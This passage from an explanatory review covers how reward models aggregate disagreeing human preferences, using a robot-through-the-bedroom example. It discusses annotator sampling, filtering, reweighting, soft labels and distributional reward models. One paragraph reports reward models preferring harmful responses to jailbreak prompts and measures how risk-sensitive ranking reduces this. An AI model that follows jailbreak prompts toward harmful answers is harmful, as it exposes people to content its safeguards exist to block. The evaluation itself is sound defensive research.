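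Some researchers defend pooled training on the ground that it respects majorities in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why RLHF performs so well despite violating almost all the basic principles of social choice theory. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the earlier paper shows that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, as happens in many datasets. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person, so the result offers little reassurance about questions on which many people would disagree.

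When people differ in their values, the case for majority rule depends on who loses and how much they lose. If people split 60/40 on three unrelated matters, about 65% will be on the winning side at least twice and only 6% will lose all three times. Most people could reasonably accept such a rule. In the bedroom example, however, the same 30% lose every time. If a minute matters equally to everyone, the majority's choice still gives the greater total benefit when *t*/*d* is between 1.6 and 3, but not when it is between 1 and 1.6.

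Majority labels are easiest to defend when the team has separate evidence that the dissenting annotators made a mistake, for example if they change their answers on a second look. A two-to-one vote does not provide that evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges this about its own data.

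## Who is asked

A majority among the annotators may not be a majority among the people who live with the robot. In the example of the three plans, pooled training protects the night workers if they make up 40% of the annotator pool (the people the team asked), but not if they make up 30%. So if night workers are 40% of the target population (the people whose judgements the model should reflect or whom its plans affect) but only 30% of the annotator pool, the robot will go through the bedroom, even if the team records every answer perfectly.

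The team needs to address whom it asks separately from how it combines their answers. Changing how it combines the answers can't add the views of people it never asked, and even with a better sample, a majority can still outvote everyone else.

The choice of annotators matters less for questions with a right answer, such as whether the robot put the cup on the table.

### How a pool becomes unrepresentative

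Some influential datasets come from very few people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 annotators for the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic-HH. Each annotator made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, so one person's taste can affect many labels.

Recruitment platforms give teams access to many more people, but not to a cross-section of the public. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced sample in their study of chatbot ratings and recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research. Of their 1,095 participants, 44% were aged 18 to 30 and only 4% were over 60, while 54% called themselves liberal or rather liberal and 19% conservative or rather conservative. Other teams don't aim for balance. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets in which people judge arguments, found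 only five whose creators selected annotators by a demographic standard, such as matching a country's population.

Collecting comparisons in only one language excludes people who don't speak it. All the comparisons in Anthropic-HH and 99% of those in PRISM are in English. A robot's owner may speak English while a grandparent in the same house does not.

Pay also affects who signs up. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, while Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. A low flat rate probably attracts more people with free time or few better-paid options. The two projects differ in too many other ways to show the effect of pay.

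To screen participants, Ali and colleagues accepted only people with Prolific approval ratings above 95%. They excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under five minutes, and looked for those who had given the same rating on all five qualities. About 25% of recruits failed these checks. Most were presumably careless, but a fast reader or someone who felt neutral about everything could also fail. Suppose a group makes up 20% of recruits, and the checks remove 40% of its members but only 21% of everyone else. The group's share of the pool then falls to 16%.

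Filters based on the answers are riskier, because they can misclassify dissent as carelessness. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers, people who click through without doing the task properly. In one, 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their working lives. Spammers made up 15% of participants in the first and 19% in the second.

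On the crowdworker survey, no filter sorted spammers from genuine annotators better than removing nobody. On the safety ratings, two filters beat that baseline, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average answers moved further from those of the genuine annotators.

Most spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. The bedroom questions show how repeating one answer can defeat a filter. The majority answers no when *t*/*d* is below 1 and yes when it is higher. If equal numbers of trips have *t*/*d* below 1, between 1 and 3, and above 3, someone who clicks "yes" without reading matches the majority on two-thirds of them. So does an honest person with *w* = 3, who answers yes only when *t*/*d* is above 3. If half the trips are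 in the contested range between 1 and 3 and the rest divide evenly, the careless clicker matches the majority on 75% of trips and the honest person on 50%.

Suppose a group makes up 30% of annotators. If a filter removes the lowest-scoring 10% of all annotators and they all belong to that group, its share drops to 22%. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* found three datasets whose creators excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the others. Researchers may also feel pressure to report high agreement. According to *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), which draws on dataset builders' experience, reviewers might take low agreement as a sign of poor data.

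### When a group is missing from the panel

Even a perfectly representative pool can leave a group out of individual questions, because only a few annotators see each one. If a group makes up a share *s* of the pool, then *n* randomly chosen annotators include none of its members with probability

(1 − *s*)ⁿ

| Group's share of the pool | No members among 3 annotators | Among 5 | Among 10 | Annotators needed for a 95% chance of at least one member |
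|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 9 |

Suppose a 20% group disagrees with everyone else about a certain kind of trip, and the team keeps only questions on which three annotators agree. All three annotators come from the larger group for 51.2% of the questions about these trips and from the smaller group for 0.8%, so the team keeps 52% of them. For 98% of the questions it keeps, the annotators agreed because the team asked nobody from the smaller group.

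Recruiting more people in the same proportions doesn't help if each question still goes to three of them. The team could instead reserve one of the three places for the smaller group. Each of these trips would then produce a split vote, so the team would at least see the disagreement.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar problem with 150 annotators, 20% of them from a minority, and five annotations for each of 500 items. Standard methods of inferring the correct label became less accurate for the minority as the two groups disagreed on more items. A method that estimated a separate label for each group recovered most of the minority's labels but was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority. Ivey and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to some items having too few minority annotators.

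### How much groups differ

A missing group matters only if its members would have answered differently. Ali and colleagues looked for such differences with a statistical model that accounted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together. They report in their abstract that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, which compares the odds of giving a higher rating, not the ratings themselves. If 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, the model would predict that about 45% of otherwise similar men would agree. The last column of the table converts the other significant results in the same way.

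| Quality rated | Groups compared | Odds ratio | Share of the first group agreeing if 50% of the second do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men, women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60, ages 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black, White | 1.58 | 61% |
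| Emotional awareness | Black, White | 1.44 | 59% |

Only these seven of the 70 comparisons were significant. All seven had p-values of 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so at least some of the differences are probably real. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. On scales from 0 to 1, training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' (p = 0.010), and training on White participants' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants' (p = 0.001). Toxicity was 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's (p = 0.002). That gap is about a seventh of the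 reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings.

The choice of annotators therefore changed the models. But a better score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't mean that one group gave better feedback, because that group's standard may be closer to GPT-4o-mini's. A fairer test would have members of each group judge whether the training gave them more of what they wanted.

People also disagreed a great deal within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for the toxicity ratings was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. An alpha of 0.38 means that people disagreed 62% as much as they would by chance. A team can use demographic labels to check whom it has asked, but it can't assume that one conservative's answer represents conservatives in general.

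The traits that matter also vary from one question to another. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the UK and US compare 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. But in Ali and colleagues' data, age made a significant difference only to ratings of helpfulness. A robotics team would have to find out for itself whether age, shift work or something else predicts how people feel about a robot in the bedroom.

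### Letting some people choose for everyone

Researchers can study these differences only if they know who gave each answer. PRISM uses an ID to link each rating to the profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, described their background and what they wanted from AI, then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses.

Kirk and colleagues recruited samples of about 300 people in the UK and the US to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas so that regions with many Prolific workers would not dominate. They acknowledge that the participants all speak English and are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

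Researchers used the PRISM dataset to test what happens when some people choose a language model for everyone. A randomly drawn group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited other participants. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people poorly. In the US sample, the models 100 men picked tended to suit the whole sample less well than those picked by 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

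More surprisingly, choices made by 100 White participants seemed to suit the US sample as a whole better than choices made by 100 representative people, but they suited non-White participants worse. A team that looked only at the overall average would have missed the worse result for non-White participants. No model came close to pleasing everyone, since even the most popular one came first only 45% of the time when US participants saw up to four models' responses side by side.

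### Options that are too alike

People can't express a preference for something that isn't among their options. To investigate this, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants to be nationally representative. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. Three responses expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

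People's choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered. Some of the variation between people may be chance, because each score is based on about seven choices, so someone who chose at random could score well away from the middle.

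The lack of variety in the models' responses is clearer. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across the models. Asking for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the lack of variety affects training. They had GPT-4o choose between responses to PRISM's prompts according to a particular set of values, then trained models on these choices. Models trained on PRISM's original responses hardly moved towards those values, while models trained on the more varied responses beat the untuned model about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn the values from the data, but not whether people like the outcome.

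The researchers then used the more varied responses to build the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. PRISM and Anthropic-HH have only one annotator per prompt.

A planner can create the same problem by proposing routes that are too similar. Suppose two routes save *t*₁ and *t*₂ minutes and cause *d*₁ and *d*₂ units of intrusion. A person prefers the first if

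*t*₁ − *t*₂ > *w*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)

If both routes cross the bedroom in the same way, *d*₁ equals *d*₂ and *w* doesn't affect the choice. Everyone picks the quicker route, so the team learns nothing about how much people mind the intrusion, however carefully it chose the annotators.

### Recruiting by group and reweighting

Teams can avoid missing a group by recruiting a set number of people from each one, which survey researchers call stratified recruitment. Petrova and colleagues used 22 overlapping groups based on country, age, ethnicity and politics, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each. This gives small groups more than their share of the data, so the researchers then adjusted the results to match the census. The usual adjustment gives each person a weight:

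weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose night workers are 30% of the target population but only 10 of the 100 people in the pool. All 90 day workers approve of a trip and all 10 night workers refuse it, so the unadjusted approval rate is 90%. Each night worker gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each day worker gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The weighted approvals total 70 and the weighted refusals total 30, which gives the correct approval rate of 70%.

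Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple version that copies the under-represented group's answers. They simulated a population in which half the people were quicker than the rest to call a tweet offensive, and a pool in which this half gave only a third of the answers. A classifier trained on this pool was less accurate than one trained on a balanced pool at predicting the share of people who would be offended, and its error grew as the two halves disagreed more. Copying the under-represented half's answers once made the predictions about as good as those from the balanced pool.

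The classifier's score for yes/no decisions barely changed, so a team that checked only this score would have missed the problem. Copying also did not help with hate speech, which was rare in the data, although it seemed to work on the most ambiguous tweets.

Weights don't add any information about a group. In the example with 10 night workers, one careless click by any of them moves the result by 3 points instead of 1. The uneven weights also make the estimate about as imprecise as one from 69 equally weighted people. If the pool contains no night workers, the formula divides by zero.

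Estimates for small groups are very rough. In a sample of 300, a group that makes up 5% of the population has about 15 members. If 70% of that group approve of something, an estimate from 15 people has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Dividing the group by age would leave only a handful of people in each age group.

Reweighting also requires the right traits. Eckman and colleagues point out that it reduces bias only when the traits used for the weights correlate with people's answers. For example, people who dislike robots may never sign up for a study about them, and weighting the sample to match the shares of day and night workers won't correct for their absence.

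A model can predict the overall figure correctly and still be wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. A team therefore needs to check its predictions for each group separately, which again requires enough people from each.

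### Whose judgements count for a plan

Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim to represent people's preferences must state whose preferences count. For a chatbot, the obvious answer is its users, but a robot may disturb someone other than the person who gave the order.

The user is the easiest person to ask, and prototypes such as APRICOT learn from a single user. But a user who sends the robot through someone else's bedroom saves time by intruding on the person sleeping there. The user's own *w* could be close to zero, and asking that user many more questions would measure it very precisely but provide little information about the sleeper's *w*.

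A household is usually small enough for the team to ask everyone, which removes the sampling problem. Some members, such as a baby or a relative with severe dementia, can't answer. A parent or carer can answer for them, but the team should record the answer as a prediction of what the member would want.

The manufacturer still has to train the first version on judgements from people in other households. Census weights would make the sample match the country as a whole, but the homes that buy robots may be richer or have more space. Even a survey of buyers would leave out the other people in their homes.

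Bystanders are harder still to include. They might be overnight guests, cleaners or neighbours who hear the robot through the floor, and the team can't list them in advance. But it can recruit people who have often been in that position and ask them to judge the plan as bystanders. The questions must make clear which position to judge from, because the same person may accept a fast drive as a passenger and object to it as a pedestrian.

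## Representing disagreement as a distribution

Once a team has asked suitable people, it can keep the spread of their answers without recording who gave which one. The simplest way is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer. If seven of ten annotators approve of a trip through the bedroom, the soft label is 0.7, whereas a majority label would be just "yes".

### Soft labels

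A team can train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on soft labels with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −*p* log σ(Δ) − (1 − *p*) log(1 − σ(Δ))

Here *p* is the share of annotators who prefer A, Δ is A's score minus B's, and σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. The best-fitting Δ for a 70/30 split is still log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and fitting unanimous judgements still pushes the scores apart without limit.

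Training on each answer separately would give the same gaps, so soft labels improve on majority labels but not on keeping every answer.

Small panels make soft labels crude. With three annotators, a question that splits people 70/30 gets a label of 1 about 34% of the time and a label of 0 about 3% of the time. These errors average out over many similar questions, but a model that memorises individual questions will learn false certainty from them. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu et al., 2026) uses soft labels in a version of DPO and counts "clearly better" as 0.9 instead of 1, so even a unanimous verdict gives a gap of only about 2.2, the log-odds of 0.9.

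Pan and colleagues also score models on contested pairs by how close their predictions are to 0.5. This target is questionable because a model that correctly predicts a 70/30 split scores worse than one that always predicts 0.5, which gets a perfect score.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on four datasets of text responses. Models trained on one of them, PersonalLLM, were about equally accurate on a benchmark of human preferences (59.2% with soft labels, 59.5% with majority labels). But the majority-label model was far more overconfident, with a cross-entropy of 1.251 against 0.729 for the soft-label model. Both scored worse than always predicting 50%, which gives 0.693, so even the soft-label model's probabilities were of little use on that benchmark.

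### Estimating disagreement from one answer

Many datasets have only one human answer per pair, so there is no share to record. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model judge each pair ten times and used the split as an estimate of how much people would disagree. They turned it into a margin:

*m* = |*s* − *n*/2| / (*n*/2)

Here *n* is the number of synthetic judgements and *s* is the number that favour one of the responses. The margin is 1 if all ten agree, 0.4 if they split seven to three, and 0 if they split evenly. The training loss becomes −log σ(Δ − *m*), where Δ is the lead of the response that the human annotator preferred. A unanimous pair needs a lead 0.6 points larger than a seven-to-three pair to reach the same loss. Contested pairs therefore get smaller leads at any stage of training, although the loss still keeps falling as the lead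 grows for both kinds of pair.

For each of 150 pairs of responses, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the model's predictions. The margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several good answers, but made almost no difference on prompts with one right answer (0.802 and 0.799). The gain of 0.054 is smaller than the standard error of either correlation, about 0.07, although testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than that error suggests.

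The estimate may also be inaccurate, because ten judgements from one language model measure that model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how people would split. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed and recommend the method only where collecting more human answers would cost too much.

### What the gap can't show

A small gap can mean that everyone has the same mild preference or that people firmly disagree. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup from the left or the right cupboard, and everyone mildly prefers the left, choosing it 70% of the time. Suppose also that 70% of people always accept a certain trip through the bedroom and 30% always refuse it. A model trained on soft labels gives both choices a gap of 0.85. The robot can safely pick either cupboard without asking, but it has good reason to ask about the bedroom.

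Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled scores follow the Borda count, proposed distributional preference learning as a way to represent the difference. In the first version of the method, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each option. It treats the option's value to a randomly chosen person as a draw from a normal distribution, so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

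where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the observed answers as probable as possible. The second version uses a row of evenly spaced scores, or bins, and predicts a probability for each bin. The chance that A wins is the total probability of the combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

Comparisons can reveal how much people disagree about an option, because a divisive option does about equally well against very different rivals. In a simulation where the population was split over the top fifth of the options, each disputed option won half its comparisons with an option worth 0.1 to everyone, and also half its comparisons with one worth 0.7. No single score can produce that pattern, but a wide distribution can approximate it, and the trained model gave the disputed options a high variance.

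This variance reflects hidden context of every kind, including random mistakes and different instructions as well as differences in values. It would remain even with unlimited answers.

For the errand's three plans, one score per plan can't match people's choices, but a model with a mean and a variance for each plan can, by giving plan A, which goes through the bedroom, a very large variance. This correctly marks A as the divisive plan. However, because A wins most of its comparisons, its fitted mean has to be the highest of the three, even though its true average value is the lowest. A planner that looked only at the means would still go through the bedroom.

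Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried the method on Anthropic-HH, where annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and only 0.53 on the two combined. The method had detected the conflict without any record of which criterion applied to each comparison. The level of r² is harder to interpret, since the version with bins gave 0.63 on the same helpfulness data.

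The spread also helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts. The version with bins did so for 32% when responses were ranked by the means of their distributions, but for only 13% when they were ranked by the 1st percentile. Ranking by the 1st percentile gave 66% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard model.

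### Telling a split from noise

A high variance can mean that people disagree about an option or that everyone finds it hard to judge. If each person answers one question about one pair, no analysis can separate these explanations, but asking each person the same question again would. Suppose 70% of answers favour A. People with fixed views would always repeat their earlier answers, while people who each chose A 70% of the time would repeat theirs only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

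Comparisons among several options provide a little more evidence. If everyone shared the same scores and made only the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, A's lead in score over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Since everyone prefers plan B to plan C, nearly everyone should then prefer A to C. Only 70% do, which rules out this kind of noise. People might still share the same scores but find A much harder to judge than the other two.

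Single comparisons are therefore enough to identify a split only if the team can assume that people's errors are about equally large for every option. They are also enough if the team only needs to predict the vote, not explain it.

Even the size of the variance is partly arbitrary. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, and they prove that two coarse quality labels per option solve this problem. Suppose a team asks people whether a route is at least acceptable and whether it is good, and puts these thresholds at 0 and 1 on the scoring scale. If 84% call the route acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1. If 60% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4.

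In their experiments, however, the labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, rather than from people asked such questions. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the mean-and-variance model without these labels scored 73.2%. On the benchmark of human preferences, the model trained with the judge's labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a Bradley–Terry model with soft labels. The ordinary models in the comparison didn't receive the judge's labels, so the gain on RewardBench may come from the judge's opinion of quality rather than from a better estimate of disagreement.

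### How reward models score contested pairs

In theory, training on every answer should give contested pairs smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, the study that sorted disputes over text responses into ten categories. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either aggregated labels or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset.

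Contested pairs of responses got score gaps similar to those of agreed pairs. For one model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better response and 1.22 when they disagreed. The gap was slightly larger, at 1.34, when annotators strongly preferred different responses. Pairs that most annotators called a tie had a gap of 0.86.

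Training on all the labels made the models less confident in general. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model's average confidence in its chosen response fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. This didn't help it identify contested pairs. A model can reduce the score gap for a new pair only if it can predict disagreement from the text, which Zhang and colleagues' single-score models apparently could not do.

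Their remedy also predicts a mean and a variance, but it learns from graded answers. If a given person's scores for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model counts this as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each answer to the actual share. The method also accounts for people's tendency to give similar scores to similar responses.

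The grades contain information that a forced choice would lose. In the made-up example below, 69% of people would choose A over B in both cases if they had to pick one.

| Answer | Weak preference (mean difference 0.25, standard deviation 0.5) | Divided opinions (mean difference 1, standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 30% | 20% |
| Tie | 62% | 17% |
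| B slightly better | 7% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 11% |

AUROC measured how well each model detected strongly contested pairs. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen strongly contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models that give each option a single score, a smaller gap between the two scores counted as a sign of disagreement.

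| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, forced choices | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded answers | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Score bins | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

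The third row uses the loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. Graded answers gave better detection than forced choices without the large drop in accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.65 would be weak support for a robot deciding when to ask permission, because many contested trips would look less contested than ordinary ones.

### Scores with several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes a divided household poorly. For plan A, a normal distribution with the right mean and variance would peak at the average, −2.3, a value nobody in the household holds.

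Score bins can represent both groups, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) cites this as an advantage of its own version of the method. But it also proves that its training objective pushes the preferred response towards the top score and the rejected one towards the bottom. With one label per pair, the model learns a confident score for each response and doesn't capture the disagreement between the groups. The paper's main results are accuracy figures on four benchmarks, which don't show whether peaks in the score distribution correspond to real differences of opinion.

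*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Its model starts from random noise and turns it into a score in several steps, guided by the prompt and response. Repeating the process produces a distribution of scores that can have any shape. The paper compares these distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, which uses a scale of 0 to 4. For 24% of the responses, the helpfulness ratings included both low and high scores.

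On helpfulness, the model's distributions were closer to the human ratings than those of a baseline that gave every response the same overall distribution (a distance of 0.804 against 1.030). On correctness, the model's distributions were closer than the baseline's by this measure but slightly further away by two others.

Distributions with several peaks also became more common as disagreement grew. They appeared for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 56% of those with a wider range, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The 38% figure is high for responses on which people nearly agreed. Since 43% of all responses had the wider range, only about 53% of the distributions with several peaks came from responses with this wider range. Each response also had only three to five human ratings, so one careless rating can look like a separate group.

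### A set of reward functions

A separate distribution for each option doesn't show which options the same people like. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions instead, each with its own complete ranking. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of options, the weighted share of functions that prefer A matches the share of people who do. A set is calibrated to within ε if

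E[(*p̂* − *p*)²] ≤ ε

where *p̂* is the share of functions, *p* is the share of people, and E is the average over the pairs that the system might produce. For the three plans, two functions are enough. One has a weight of 0.7 and ranks the plans A, B, C, while the other has a weight of 0.3 and ranks them B, C, A. Together they reproduce all three results exactly.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, can always reach a given ε, however large the population is. Their proof uses the rankings of *k* people chosen at random. The average squared difference between the share among those *k* people and the true share is at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 7 are enough for 20 points. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the functions from anonymous answers. Halpern and colleagues also show that no efficient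 method can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP.

The method trains the reward functions one at a time. The first learns from soft labels, and each later one learns from the remaining errors. The method readjusts the weights after adding each function. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions had a lower calibration error than any single reward function that always picks one option, and the gains tapered off at about six functions.

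Always predicting the majority choice is a weak baseline for two of the datasets. On a 70/30 pair, it has a squared error of 0.09, while predicting 50% has an error of only 0.04. Averaged over a dataset, predicting 50% for every pair beats the majority rule whenever the average majority is below 75%, and it was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels would have been a stronger baseline because it also predicts probabilities.

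A calibrated set may also misrepresent the people behind the data, because populations with different rankings can produce the same pairwise results. Suppose half a household ranks three plans X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every comparison splits evenly, and Y is everyone's second choice. If the halves instead rank the plans X, Z, Y and Y, Z, X, every comparison still splits evenly, but Z is now everyone's second choice and the natural compromise. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any set that matches the shares in the comparisons. To learn which plan people would rank first or second, a team needs to ask for rankings.

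Their method also lets a team remove outliers, meaning functions that disagree with people unusually often. They prove that removing extreme outliers has a limited effect on calibration, but the choice of cut-off matters. Across the three pairs of plans, the larger group's function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 20% of the time, and the night workers' function does so 47% of the time. A team that removed every function with more than twice the lowest disagreement rate would remove the night workers' function.

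A chatbot can use several reward functions directly. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh suggest showing users several good responses when preferences conflict, or choosing a reward function at random for each request. Chua and colleagues warn that methods designed for diversity can still select one target and discard other acceptable options. A robot with a single errand can hardly avoid choosing one option and discarding the rest.

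### Adding up the steps of a plan

All these experiments used text responses. A planner must also combine predictions for several steps. Suppose a plan includes two trips through the bedroom, and a model correctly predicts 70% approval for each. If the same 30% of people object to both trips, 70% accept both. If entirely different people object to each trip, only 40% accept both.

Separate distributions for the two trips can't distinguish these cases. A set of reward functions can, because each function scores both trips, but the team couldn't use anonymous answers about single trips to tell which set is right. The team would have to ask people about the whole plan or record who gave each answer.

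## Modelling individual annotators and groups

If a team records who gave each answer, it can model annotators separately. The record doesn't need names, only an ID that links each person's answers. An annotator model predicts how a particular person or group would answer, rather than how annotators answer on average.

### Recovering the two exchange rates

Suppose a team asks many people about one trip each. Every trip causes 1 unit of intrusion and saves between 0 and 4 minutes. As before, 70% of people approve of trips that save between 1 and 3 minutes, and everyone agrees about the rest.

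If the team knew that people never make mistakes or waver, it could infer both exchange rates from the points where approval jumps, though it still wouldn't know who holds which rate. Without that assumption, the same answers also fit a population in which everyone is alike and has a 70% chance of approving any trip between 1 and 3 minutes. The team can't distinguish these populations with only one answer per person, however many people it asks.

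Two answers per person can. Suppose everyone judges a trip that saves 1.5 minutes and another that saves 2.5:

| Answers to the two trips | Two groups, *w* = 1 and *w* = 3 | Everyone wavers alike |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 70% | 49% |
| Yes to one, no to the other | 0% | 42% |
| No to both | 30% | 9% |

Each trip on its own gets 70% approval in both populations, so only the link between a person's answers reveals the difference.

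The team can estimate each person's rate, *w*, by asking about more trips. If the trips save 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 minutes, a person with *w* = 1 switches from no to yes between the first two, and a person with *w* = 3 switches between the last two. If the team always picks the next trip from the middle of the remaining range, five questions narrow a person's rate to within an eighth of a minute. The team can do this only if it has kept the contested trips.

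Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version for any yes/no question:

D(different people) − D(same person) = τ/2

The first term is the chance that two people give different answers, and the second is the chance that one person gives different answers when asked twice. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance across people of their average answers, with yes counted as 1 and no as −1. It equals twice the difference between the two terms. In the two-group population the difference is 0.42 − 0, so τ is 0.84. If everyone has the same chance of answering yes, the difference is 0.42 − 0.42, so τ is 0.

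Repeated questions don't show whether people who answer inconsistently are wavering or have no view. Approval would also be 70% if 40% of people firmly approved and the other 60% had no view and tossed a coin. The difference would then be 0.12, which a mixture of firm and wavering people could also produce. Saravanan and colleagues show that an option to abstain measures how many people have no view, and that a team needs both abstentions and repeated questions to distinguish firm views, wavering views and no view. They tested this only on simulated data.

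### A case where dropping disagreement works

Knowing who gave each answer also helps a team rank options by average value, which it can't do reliably from anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that this holds even when people answer with some randomness. Two answers from each person are enough for the team to estimate how widely values vary and partly correct for this variation.

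If one annotator of every type judges every pair, a method that uses only unanimous answers can recover the average score difference exactly. Suppose there are two types of people, and A's score minus B's is 1 for one type and −3 for the other, so the average is −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both annotators choose A 3.5% of the time and both choose B 25.6% of the time. The natural logarithm of their ratio is −2, and dividing by the number of types gives the average, −1.

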